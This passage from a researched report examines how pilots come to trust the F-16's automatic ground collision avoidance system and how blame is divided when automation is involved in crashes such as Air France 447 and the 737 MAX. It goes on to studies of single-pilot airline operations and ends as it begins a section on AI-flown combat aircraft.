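The program's supporters had made this harder to object to by promoting the system as a combat improvement. If a pilot can attack from a lower height at the same risk, the Air Force may well want that. But neither the pilot nor the Air Force can easily tell whether the risk is the same. The designers estimated that the system would have prevented up to 98 percent of past accidents of this type. If that figure held for new kinds of flying, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many potential collisions before as many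 of them died. The figure came from accidents in which pilots had no such protection, though, and pilots who deliberately test the limits might get into trouble in different ways.

Test pilots argued about the chevrons for the same reason. The chevrons help a pilot anticipate when the system will act, and Lyons and colleagues found that this increased trust. But a pilot could also use the closing gap between them to judge how much lower they can go. Pilots who test aircraft during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test whether an aircraft is ready for squadron use wanted them on.

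Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment in which some pilots would fly with the chevrons and others without, to see whether one group flew lower. This is a good design because interviews are a poor way to find out how low pilots fly. Pilots may not notice a gradual change, and those who do have reason to keep quiet about it.

### Pilots in the squadrons

The test pilots knew the system far better than the pilots who would have to use it, so Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*. The pilots' trust varied with their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation, much as earlier research on automation had found.

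Only about 12 percent of these pilots, or roughly 17 people, had ever experienced an activation. The rest had to judge the system by their training, other people's stories, and the fact that it had never activated on their own flights. The test pilots' trust grew as they watched the system work, whereas these pilots had to rely more on its reputation. In September 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) pointed readers to head-up display video of the system recovering a jet whose pilot had passed out. Such a recording can give thousands of pilots some of what the test pilots learned from their own flights, but videos of uneventful patrols on which the pilot found the system a nuisance are unlikely to circulate.

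Richardson's 2017 dissertation, *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analyzed a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, taken shortly after Auto-GCAS entered service. Richardson was also one of Lyons's co-authors, so this is almost certainly the same survey and should not count as a second confirmation. Richardson tested a standard model in which people use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use, and concluded that the model fits Auto-GCAS. However, a single survey can't show whether pilots leave the system on because they think it useful, or come to think it useful because it has been on for months without bothering them.

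Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's operational use. They asked how the pilots' opinions had developed, whether they understood the system, what stories they had heard, and whether it had changed their flying. Some influences raised trust and others lowered it, but the pilots generally received the system well. Their approval matters more than the test pilots', because they had not helped to build the system. The results come from the first year of the study, which is too early to tell whether pilots will fly lower with the system. Such habits could take years to form, as pilots who remember flying without it retire.

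### Counting the saves

The Air Force calls it a save when the system recovers an aircraft that would otherwise have crashed. There had been four saves by September 2016. In May 2020 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counted 10 pilots and nine F-16s saved, and another save followed that July. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest Air Force count, with 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. That count is undated and may now be too low. There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats.

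Counting a save requires a judgment about what the pilot would have done without the system. There is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious, but other cases can be less clear. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves in the F-22, another fighter with a version of the system, while Lockheed Martin counts only one, apparently because they had different data and the software versions differed. In one of these incidents, the system took over at 4,520 feet above the sea, with the jet diving at 42 degrees and 800 miles an hour, and the jet came within 1,730 feet of the water. It was losing nearly 800 feet a second, so by a rough calculation the pilot had about two more seconds to begin the same recovery. A pilot who had just noticed the dive could have survived without help, but a disoriented one probably would not have.

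Even with some doubtful cases, the saves are impressive evidence that the system works, but they are the only part of its record that is easy to find. AFRL's public tallies do not include unwanted activations, crashes that the system failed to prevent, or flights on which pilots had switched it off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that when the count stood at four pilots saved, the squadron that had tested Auto-GCAS was still testing fixes for problems found in the field. Kevin Price, an AFRL expert and former F-16 pilot, nevertheless said that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that carry it. An outsider would need data on crashes as well as saves to check that claim.

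The armed services have accepted Auto-GCAS. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Who did the research, and on what kind of machine

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the studies of test pilots and engineers. The co-authors included people from AFRL, NASA and the Air Force's flight test organization, which all helped develop the system. Co-author Mark Skoog of NASA had published technical work on the system's terrain maps. Test pilots form a small community, and someone who thought poorly of the engineers might hesitate to say so to a team that included the engineers' colleagues. The strongly favorable ratings are therefore less informative than the complaints about rumors, rivalries and money, which the authors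 had no obvious reason to invent.

Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped to develop the system may have been biased in its favor, and that their interviews can't prove what caused trust. The study also had no comparison case, which they don't mention. Pilots respected the engineers, the system rarely interfered, and it worked very well, so nobody can tell how much respect for the engineers would have increased pilots' trust in a worse system. The F-16's earlier warning systems suggest that the effect would have been small.

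The goal of Auto-GCAS was also unusually easy to agree on, because no pilot wants to hit the ground. Nobody had to decide what counted as ground, whereas people over Uruzgan had to decide what counted as a threat. The system acts for a few seconds and then gives the controls back. Engineers could test it against a map, and pilots could see whether it had worked. Human teammates would have no test this simple for an AI-flown aircraft that chose its own tactics.

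AFRL has also developed a version of the system that prevents collisions between aircraft, which account for about a quarter of F-16 losses. Flight tests in 2017 showed that it could work without interfering with close-in combat training. Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding terrain because their changing positions can't be read from a map, so each jet has to keep transmitting its position to the others. Some years after the tests, the program still lacked a fast, encrypted data link that the Air Force could use in service, and F-16 pilots still had to avoid one another without the system's help.

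## Who is blamed when automation fails

The Air Force credits Auto-GCAS with a save when it pulls a jet away from the ground, but when automation contributes to a crash, people often blame the pilot first. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traces this imbalance through the history of the autopilot and finds that courts and regulators kept holding people responsible for flying even as machines did more of it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

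### How the pilot stayed responsible

The argument begins with the shift of control from pilots to machines. In 1947, a US military transport flew from Newfoundland to England on instructions stored on punched cards. *Time* reported that most of the crew had little to do and passed the time playing cards and reading books. Elish and Hwang quote similar articles from the period, which presented the autopilot more as a replacement for pilots than as a tool for them.

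Under US regulations, the pilot in command is still "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Autopilots must meet their own standards, but these assume that a pilot can step in. US guidance for small airplanes assumes that a pilot will start correcting a malfunction three seconds after noticing it in cruise and one second after noticing it on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported those times.

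By these standards, an autopilot that hands control to the pilot as designed has worked correctly. If the airplane then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that could have failed. The person nearest the failure therefore gets the blame, even if the designers gave that person a nearly impossible job. Elish and Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge".

Only some of the lawsuits they collected support this. In one, a small airplane crashed in an airliner's wake, and the court blamed the small airplane's pilot, partly for not switching on the autopilot. In another, an airliner hit a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally knocked an unguarded switch. The autopilot's maker won because its manual had warned about the switch. But an appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft maker Piper in a case with good evidence that an autopilot had malfunctioned.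 And when a malfunction injured an airline passenger, a court required the airline to prove that it could not have prevented it.

In airline cases, the airline usually pays the damages, not the pilot. The lawsuits are therefore better evidence that manufacturers were hard to sue than that pilots took the blame. Elish's later paper avoids this problem by focusing on public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

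Elish also accepts that not every failure creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and by the time the press covered the story, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to be blamed mainly right after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has time to investigate.

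### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people aboard. *Final Report* (2012), a presentation by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, begins the sequence of events with ice crystals blocking the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit at 35,000 feet.

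At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The airplane also switched from normal to alternate control law. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under alternate law, the computers no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the airplane, as they do under normal law.

According to the BEA, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the airplane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. The other copilot noticed that they had lost the speed readings and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the airplane kept climbing. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. He set full thrust and pulled back again. The airplane reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

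The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and stopped at about the time the captain came back, although the airplane was by then deep in a stall and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The warning depended on readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the measured speed dropped too low, the computers rejected these readings and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he apparently reacted by pulling up, which stopped the warning. The airplane hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

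The BEA set up a group of pilots, a doctor and a cognitive scientist to work out why the crew acted as they did. Its report connects most of their mistakes to training or design:

| What the crew did | What made it more likely |
|---|---|
| Pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected | They had no practice at flying by hand at high altitude |
| Never started the procedure for unreliable airspeed | Fault messages listed the consequences but not the cause, and they had practiced only with a scenario they knew in advance |
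| Did not respond to the stall warning | They had met it only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected it |
| Pulled up again late in the fall | The warning returned when they lowered the nose |

These circumstances explain some of the mistakes better than others. Crews on earlier flights that lost their speed readings had also failed to use the procedure, and had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. The BEA concluded that other crews might well ignore a first warning. But none of those earlier flights had strayed far from its path. The long pull on the stick was therefore unusual, even if poor training and a confusing cockpit contributed to it.

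Elish points out that American headlines focused on the pilots. A CNN story that Elish considers typical began with their failure to react, and only later mentioned that Airbus had known about the icing and had begun replacing the probes. This shows how a moral crumple zone can form, but a few news stories can't establish how the public divided the blame. Counting stories published over several years, in France and Brazil as well as the United States, would be a better test.

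### Seventeen years in the French courts

French judges disagreed about the case for years. Investigating judges dropped it in 2019, an appeals chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus on April 17, 2023, according to the Paris appeals court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The lower court found that the companies had made errors but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed against the acquittal.

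On May 21, 2026, the appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court's summary of the faults it found, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), lists four for Airbus. The company had not provided a message explaining the cause of the failure, had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident, had underestimated the danger of blocked probes, and had been slow to inform airlines. The court also found that Air France had trained its crews badly for this emergency and had mishandled their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

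Two of the court's findings conflict with the BEA report. The court held that Airbus should have classified the failure as "hazardous", not "major", which would have led the European regulator to act. After the accident, the regulator's test pilots tried the failure in a simulator and confirmed "major", but unlike the crew of Flight 447, they knew it was coming. The court also accepted expert advice that the crew could still have recovered the airplane at 35,000 feet, while the BEA thought it was probably too late by the time the captain returned, at about that height. If the BEA is right, the copilots had less than two minutes to understand what was happening.

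The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that each fault it listed contributed in an "indirect but certain" way, since a company's negligence can help cause a crash without being the only cause. The presiding judge reasoned more carefully, saying that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

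In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the SNPL, a French airline pilots' union, welcomed the convictions. They may not stand, because both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the investigating judges' decision of 2019. AllAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that in September a Paris court also gave the airline Swiftair the maximum fine, for a crash in the Sahel.

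The long case partly supports Elish's argument. The pilots took much of the early blame and, being dead, could not answer it. But the families kept up their pressure on the companies, and after 17 years a court agreed with them. A moral crumple zone may last only until people with lawyers and a good investigation report challenge it, although few of those blamed have both.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

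In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the airplane handled. The software used only one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

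Early on, much of the argument was about the pilots. After the first crash, Boeing directed airlines to an existing procedure, cutting power to the motor that MCAS uses to tilt the tail surface. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that crews had not completely followed the company's procedures. The Ethiopian crew had cut the power, but the airplane was flying so fast that they couldn't move the surface by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had left the engines at takeoff thrust, which was a mistake and the cause of much of the speed.

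Investigators then found causes outside the cockpit. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, maintenance errors and the crew's handling of the emergency. A US House committee learned that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, whereas Boeing had assumed about four in its safety analysis. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines.

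The early reaction fits Elish's idea, but the blame didn't stay on the pilots. Elish explains the difference between Flight 447 and the Therac-25 partly by whether the machine performed as designed. That can't explain why the blame shifted in the MAX case, since MCAS responded as designed to the false reading it received. It probably mattered more that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, and that a second crew crashed in much the same way within five months. A single crash with a less obvious cause might have left the pilots with more of the blame.

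The MAX case may also have created a moral crumple zone inside Boeing. According to the company's settlement with prosecutors, senior management had not facilitated the deception. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, who was one of the two technical pilots. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. He fits the concept imperfectly because he had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual and so had some control over what pilots learned. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing at the government's request.

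A fatal crash in 2018 fits the idea better. An Uber test car driving itself in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian its software had failed to recognize. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down and, according to the police, had been streaming a television show. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but Uber had asked one person to watch a car that rarely needed help and to react within seconds when it did.

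### The case for holding pilots responsible

One objection to Elish's idea is that pilots do make errors that matter. The crew of Flight 447 had enough information to recognize a stall, and other crews got through the same failure safely. Elish doesn't deny this, and writes that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. But the definition depends on the person having had "limited control", which is true of almost everyone in a large system, and Elish never says how limited that control must be.

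Investigators can judge a crew's mistake more exactly by asking what other trained crews would have done in the same position. They can often find out from earlier incidents and simulator trials. If most crews would have made the same mistake, punishing one of them won't prevent the next accident. By this test, failing to start the airspeed procedure is weak evidence of a problem specific to the crew of Flight 447, while holding the nose up is stronger evidence.

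Safety is another argument for having one person in charge. The US regulation that makes the pilot in command responsible also allows that pilot to break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. A captain who answers for the flight can refuse to take off in bad weather even if the airline loses money. In *Safeguarding Pilot Authority*, the European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions, asks for continued investment in pilots' authority and "ethical responsibility". Pilots evidently want to keep their responsibility, since losing it might also mean losing their authority.

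The need to decide within seconds whether to break off a landing is a good reason to keep a pilot in command, but not to blame that pilot for everything. Deciding whether an airliner should have a clearer fault message is less urgent, and the captain can't change the message anyway. An airline pilot can have full authority over the flight while the manufacturer is responsible for the design.

A more troubling objection is that nobody may have to answer for the result if everyone shares the responsibility. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of "many hands". After the Uruzgan strike, the Army's inquiry could reprimand its own officers but not the Air Force crew. According to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*, the fines for Flight 447 amounted to a few minutes of either company's revenue. No jury convicted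 anyone over the MAX. A pilot who loses a license or goes to prison suffers far more than a company that pays such a fine.

### Dividing the responsibility

Elish and Hwang propose making manufacturers liable for more of the harm involving their automated systems. They focus on driverless cars but think the same principles could be applied to aviation. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody proves that it was careless. Courts usually require a defect, so the user may be liable when a system works as designed but behaves in a way the user didn't expect. Elish and Hwang would treat that unexpected behavior as a defect, unless the manufacturer had disclosed how the system makes decisions and given the user enough guidance and control to step in.

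The exception needs careful wording, because a manufacturer could try to meet it by adding warnings to the manual. The autopilot maker in the mountain crash won its case that way. Elish and Hwang set a much higher standard, requiring that users be able to understand the system well enough to intervene effectively. Boeing would have failed to meet it with the MAX, and Airbus might have failed with the A330's stall warning, since the BEA found that pilots' documentation did not describe how the warning worked.

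Elish and Hwang also suggest special training for people who operate self-driving vehicles, which courts could consider when dividing liability. Airline pilots already have such training, so they could fairly be held responsible for more than an ordinary driver, provided the airline had trained them for the failure they met. The Paris court divided responsibility similarly, asking what Airbus could have done about messages, procedures and warnings to airlines, and what Air France could have done about training and incident reports. This is more demanding than blaming everyone jointly, because each company had to answer for its own specific failures.

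In MIT Technology Review, Elish adds that regulators of self-driving cars should consider whether the role they give a safety driver is reasonable. Regulators could check this before an accident. For example, if a manufacturer's safety case depends on a pilot reacting within four seconds, an aviation regulator can test ordinary airline pilots in a simulator without telling them what will fail.

On most international flights, a treaty requires the airline to pay for a passenger's death up to a set amount, even if nobody was negligent, so families can get some money without proving that a pilot made a mistake. But many also want someone to admit what went wrong. The head of the Flight 447 families' association, who had lost a son in the crash, called the convictions justice despite the tiny fines.

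### Reporting without blame

Aviation has a way of learning from mistakes without finding anyone guilty. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

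In 1976 NASA began running a national reporting system for near misses. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA, which funds the system, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so the system is not strictly "no-blame". Many in the industry prefer the term "just culture", which means protecting people who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless.

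A court needs a victim, a defendant and proof that the defendant harmed the victim, and it usually considers a single accident years later. A reporting system can collect reports of thousands of small failures that harmed nobody, including from the people who made the mistakes, who would have good reason to keep quiet in court. But it can't compensate a family or force a company to produce its documents. It also can't give reliable failure rates, because nobody knows how many people don't report.

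Someone also has to act on the reports. Before Flight 447, the airline, Airbus and the regulators had exchanged a lot of information about iced probes. They concentrated on replacing the probes, assumed that crews would use the airspeed procedure, and did not notice that crews repeatedly failed to use it. The BEA found that many crew reports were too vague to be useful, and that the French regulator had trouble sorting the reports because there were so many and their importance varied so much.

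The Paris court's decision to count Air France's handling of these reports as a fault may help, because it punished the company rather than the pilots who wrote them. Airlines might react by collecting less information that could incriminate them, but courts could discourage this by treating a failure to collect reports as negligence too.

An incomplete report also contributed to the first MAX crash. The day before, a different Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault on the same airplane. They cut the power to the tail motor and flew on to Jakarta. Their report listed several faults but did not mention that the stall warning had been active throughout the flight or that they had cut the power. Mechanics worked on the reported faults and returned the airplane to service. The next crew took off without knowing what had happened on the previous flight or that cutting the power had worked.

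## The proposal to fly airliners with one pilot

Airbus and the French jet maker Dassault want to let one pilot fly alone for part of a flight, so how much the second pilot adds has become a practical question. Air France 447 and the two MAX flights all crashed with at least two pilots in the cockpit. On other flights, unknown to the passengers, one pilot caught what the other had missed.

In what regulators call extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots handle takeoff and landing together. During the cruise, one of them leaves to sleep and the other flies with the autopilot on. In the version European researchers tested, the break lasts up to two and a half hours, including time to wake up properly. A more radical version, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot aboard for the whole flight, with more automation and perhaps help from the ground. European rules currently require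 two pilots on all jet airliners, and on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats.

### Why manufacturers and airlines want it

Airlines put three or four pilots on very long flights so they can take turns resting. According to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, some of those flights could fly with two if one pilot could manage the cruise alone. This appeals to airlines that struggle to hire enough pilots. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* describes a joint project in which Airbus and Cathay Pacific hoped to introduce smaller crews on long flights by 2025. FLYING's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions Say* reports that more than 40 countries have asked ICAO, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, to help make single-pilot operations possible.

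Supporters can also point to history. Airliners once carried up to five people in the cockpit, including a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Equipment replaced those three while flying became much safer. Pilots already fly alone at times. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and either can leave to use the toilet. A pilot who has slept in a proper rest area might well land the airplane better than one who has stayed awake all night beside a colleague.

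The savings are less certain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In that study's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) went through an airline's costs item by item and expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer hours. If they did, some of the extra sleep would only make up for the longer day and wouldn't improve safety.

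### Why pilots object

In 2022, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, told ICAO that no alternative was yet safer than having a second qualified and rested pilot in the cockpit, according to Fortune (2022). A lone pilot can faint or fall asleep without anyone noticing. In an emergency, that pilot has to fly, navigate and talk to controllers with nobody checking the work.

The US pilots' union, ALPA (2024), called the proposal a "profit-over-safety scheme". Manufacturers do have sales at stake, but pilots' unions would have reason to oppose smaller crews even if the change were safe, because their members' jobs are at stake. In *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025), ALPA cited a medical journal article as new research supporting its position. The article, *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* by Simons,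 Maher and colleagues (2025), gives the judgment of experienced aviation doctors. But Ries Simons was also a subcontractor on EASA's project, so the article isn't fully independent confirmation of that project's findings.

The European Cockpit Association argues that automation often fails in new or ambiguous situations, and that pilots, as the "safety conscience" of air transport, have to resist commercial pressure. These are good reasons to keep a pilot with real authority, but one pilot could have that authority, so the case for a second depends on what two pilots do for each other.

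### Nine crews in a simulator

For the EASA project, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 (*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, 2025). Each crew flew two scenarios. On each flight, the first officer flew alone while the captain "rested" in a briefing room or at the coffee bar.

In one of them, the cabin crew called four times over about 35 minutes about a sick passenger, who got worse, recovered somewhat and then had a heart attack. Four of the nine first officers called the captain back after the first or second call, and five waited until the heart attack. One of those five had already turned toward Lisbon, overlooking that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The first officer realized this while going through the decision with the captain, and they went to Faro instead. The researchers suggest that a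 lone pilot could get some of this benefit by explaining the problem aloud to a rubber duck, as programmers do, but a duck can't ask challenging questions.

In the other scenario, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The first officers rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. Their median rating while alone was 7.9, compared with 3 in the sick-passenger scenario, though two gave a 10 and two gave a 0. All nine carried out the checklist steps correctly. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because doing so set off another alarm.

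On eight of the 18 flights, the first officer chose a diversion airport before the captain was allowed to take part, and in four of those cases the crew later changed it. These changes weren't necessarily corrections of mistakes, especially since the captain outranked the first officer. Having two pilots also didn't guarantee a good decision. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, which ruled out every nearby airport and added about an hour to a flight that needed to land as soon as possible. The researchers couldn't establish whether the crews left it out deliberately.

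The experiment had no comparison group flying the same scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so it doesn't measure how many more errors a lone pilot makes. The captains also hadn't slept. They were supposed to do nothing for 15 minutes after being called back, because people think poorly when they have just woken up. In the hydraulic scenario, six of the nine captains started helping before the 15 minutes were up. It was optimistic to expect captains to wait during an emergency when they were responsible for the flight.

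First officers also said they would feel pressure not to wake a captain without a good reason. When both pilots are in their seats, neither has to decide whether a problem is serious enough to wake the other. Norwegian first officers told Wahl and colleagues that a similar pressure was a reason they did not fly by hand.

In a separate experiment, Rutten and colleagues studied fatigue in an A320 simulator. They report that 80 percent of the crews had high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and that several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes.

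### Where Europe stands

In June 2025, the researchers concluded that nobody could currently show that the cruise version is as safe as flying with two pilots. They were most concerned about detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, replacing cross-checks, and relying on someone who has just woken up. They also noted that healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks, which is less than the two and a half hours they would be alone under the plan.

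This doesn't show that smaller crews are unsafe, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers the details they needed to assess the planned systems. But the manufacturers want the change, so it is reasonable to expect them to prove that smaller crews are safe. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, IFALPA calls the outcome both "a clear validation" of pilots' concerns and "not a final verdict", and the second description is more accurate.

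EASA had been considering allowing limited single-pilot flying from 2027. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that it has set that work aside. EASA plans instead to develop "smart cockpit" equipment, such as systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, and to test it first on flights with two pilots. None of the 12 rulemaking tasks added in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) concerns reduced crews.

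In May 2026 the agency went further and recommended, in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (EASA, 2026), that airlines keep two authorized people in the cockpit throughout the flight, even while a pilot is in the toilet. The document cites four events with a lone pilot, including the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a copilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain. The second person can be a flight attendant, who can open the door and raise the alarm but can't check the pilot's flying. Airlines don't have to follow the recommendation, and one that can demonstrate equal safety by other means may be excused from it. The agency is preparing for more automation in the cockpit, though not yet for fewer pilots. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September EASA was moving toward specific requirements for different uses of artificial intelligence.

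National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the American regulator will no longer let one pilot fly certain Citation business jets that were certified for two. The FAA found that these jets had accidents about twice as often as smaller Citations when both were flown by one pilot. The comparison therefore can't show how a second pilot would have affected the accident rate.

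### What pilots say about it

*Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) reports an online survey of 125 active, former and trainee pilots. About 81 percent rejected reduced crews. On a scale from 1 to 5, acceptance averaged 2.12 for having one pilot during the cruise and 1.59 for having one pilot for the whole flight. In their written answers, pilots who could imagine accepting one pilot during the cruise wanted very reliable automation, support from the ground and clear procedures. Many thought automation was a valuable help but could not replace a colleague.

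Pilots who trusted automation were somewhat more willing to accept reduced crews (a correlation of 0.32), and older pilots were somewhat less willing (−0.21). Fear for their jobs had almost no relation to their answers. Kranich and colleagues infer that pilots object mainly on safety grounds. That may be true, but the survey didn't measure job fears very consistently, and when nearly everyone rejects an idea, there is little variation in their answers to explain. The respondents were volunteers, so the 81 percent figure can't be generalized to all pilots. Their opinions are also weak evidence about safety, since the proposed systems are not yet in service.

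*Airline Pilots in the Age of AI* (Harvey, 2026) discusses the dispute in the context of pilots' working lives. The open-access book reports a global study of airline pilots and describes AI as an existential threat to them, in an industry already hurt by a pandemic and wars. IFALPA supported the research. Support from a federation can help a researcher reach pilots in many countries, but pilots recruited this way may be more likely than others to share the federation's views.

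### Which of the second pilot's jobs a machine can do

Fieldwork gives a better idea of what the second pilot contributes than either side's slogans do. Hutchins's crews cross-checked speeds, Holder's divided up interruptions, and Nergård's treated safety as joint work. Machines can already do parts of this:

| What the second pilot does | What machines can do so far |
|---|---|
| Checks figures and settings | Compare known quantities, such as two weights |
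| Questions a plan | Little; pilots in Munich asked for a system that suggests airports |
| Shares the work | Hold the flight path and lead a pilot through a checklist |
| Notices that a colleague is ill or asleep | Detect some signs, such as closing eyes |
| Lands if the other pilot can't | Land test aircraft and some small airplanes automatically |

A machine may be better than a colleague at simple comparisons. The two pilots at Melbourne accepted green dot speeds 40 knots apart, a discrepancy that software would have caught easily. But software can compare a destination with the weather only if someone has supplied the right weather data, and it may have no information about why the crew wants to go there. Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could cross-check every task and decision.

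Even a second pilot can be slow to notice a medical problem. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and the average was 90 seconds. A monitoring system would have to be as quick. If a flight attendant looked in every 15 minutes instead, and a collapse was equally likely at any moment, it would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. Software that watches for odd control inputs won't help much in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for a long time. A drowsiness alarm could be faster, but if it often woke the resting pilot for nothing, crews would come to resent it, as F-16 pilots resented their early ground warnings.

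Researchers could settle much of the rest by repeating the Munich experiment with the comparison it lacked. They would assign crews at random to fly overnight with both pilots at the controls, with one pilot asleep, or with one asleep and the new equipment switched on. They would plant problems, such as a misheard altitude or a closed airport, and secretly ask some pilots to stop responding. Then they would record how many problems went unnoticed and for how long. The Munich study had 18 flights in total. If pairs missed 10 percent of the planted problems and lone pilots missed 20 percent, the researchers would need roughly 200 problems in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if some crews were better than others.

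No simulator study could be large enough to measure the risk of a very rare disaster. EASA's plan to try the equipment on ordinary flights would help, because airlines could record whether the equipment or the second pilot detected a problem first, and how often the equipment raised a false alarm. But those flights can't show how a pilot behaves after two hours alone at night, so the simulator would still be necessary. For the version with only one pilot aboard, the experiment would also have to include takeoffs and landings, and the pilot could not have a resting colleague to call.

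## Air Force pilots and aircraft flown by AI

Airbus and Dassault want one airline pilot to fly alone for a few hours. The US Air Force has gone further and ordered jets with no pilot aboard, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). AI software flies them, and a pilot in a nearby fighter gives them instructions. They are not yet in service, and most of what researchers know about working with AI-flown aircraft comes from interviews, simulators and flight tests. These studies are brief compared with Cullen's fieldwork among Reaper crews, and pilots had to imagine a machine they had never flown with to answer some of the questions.

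### The jets and their first operators

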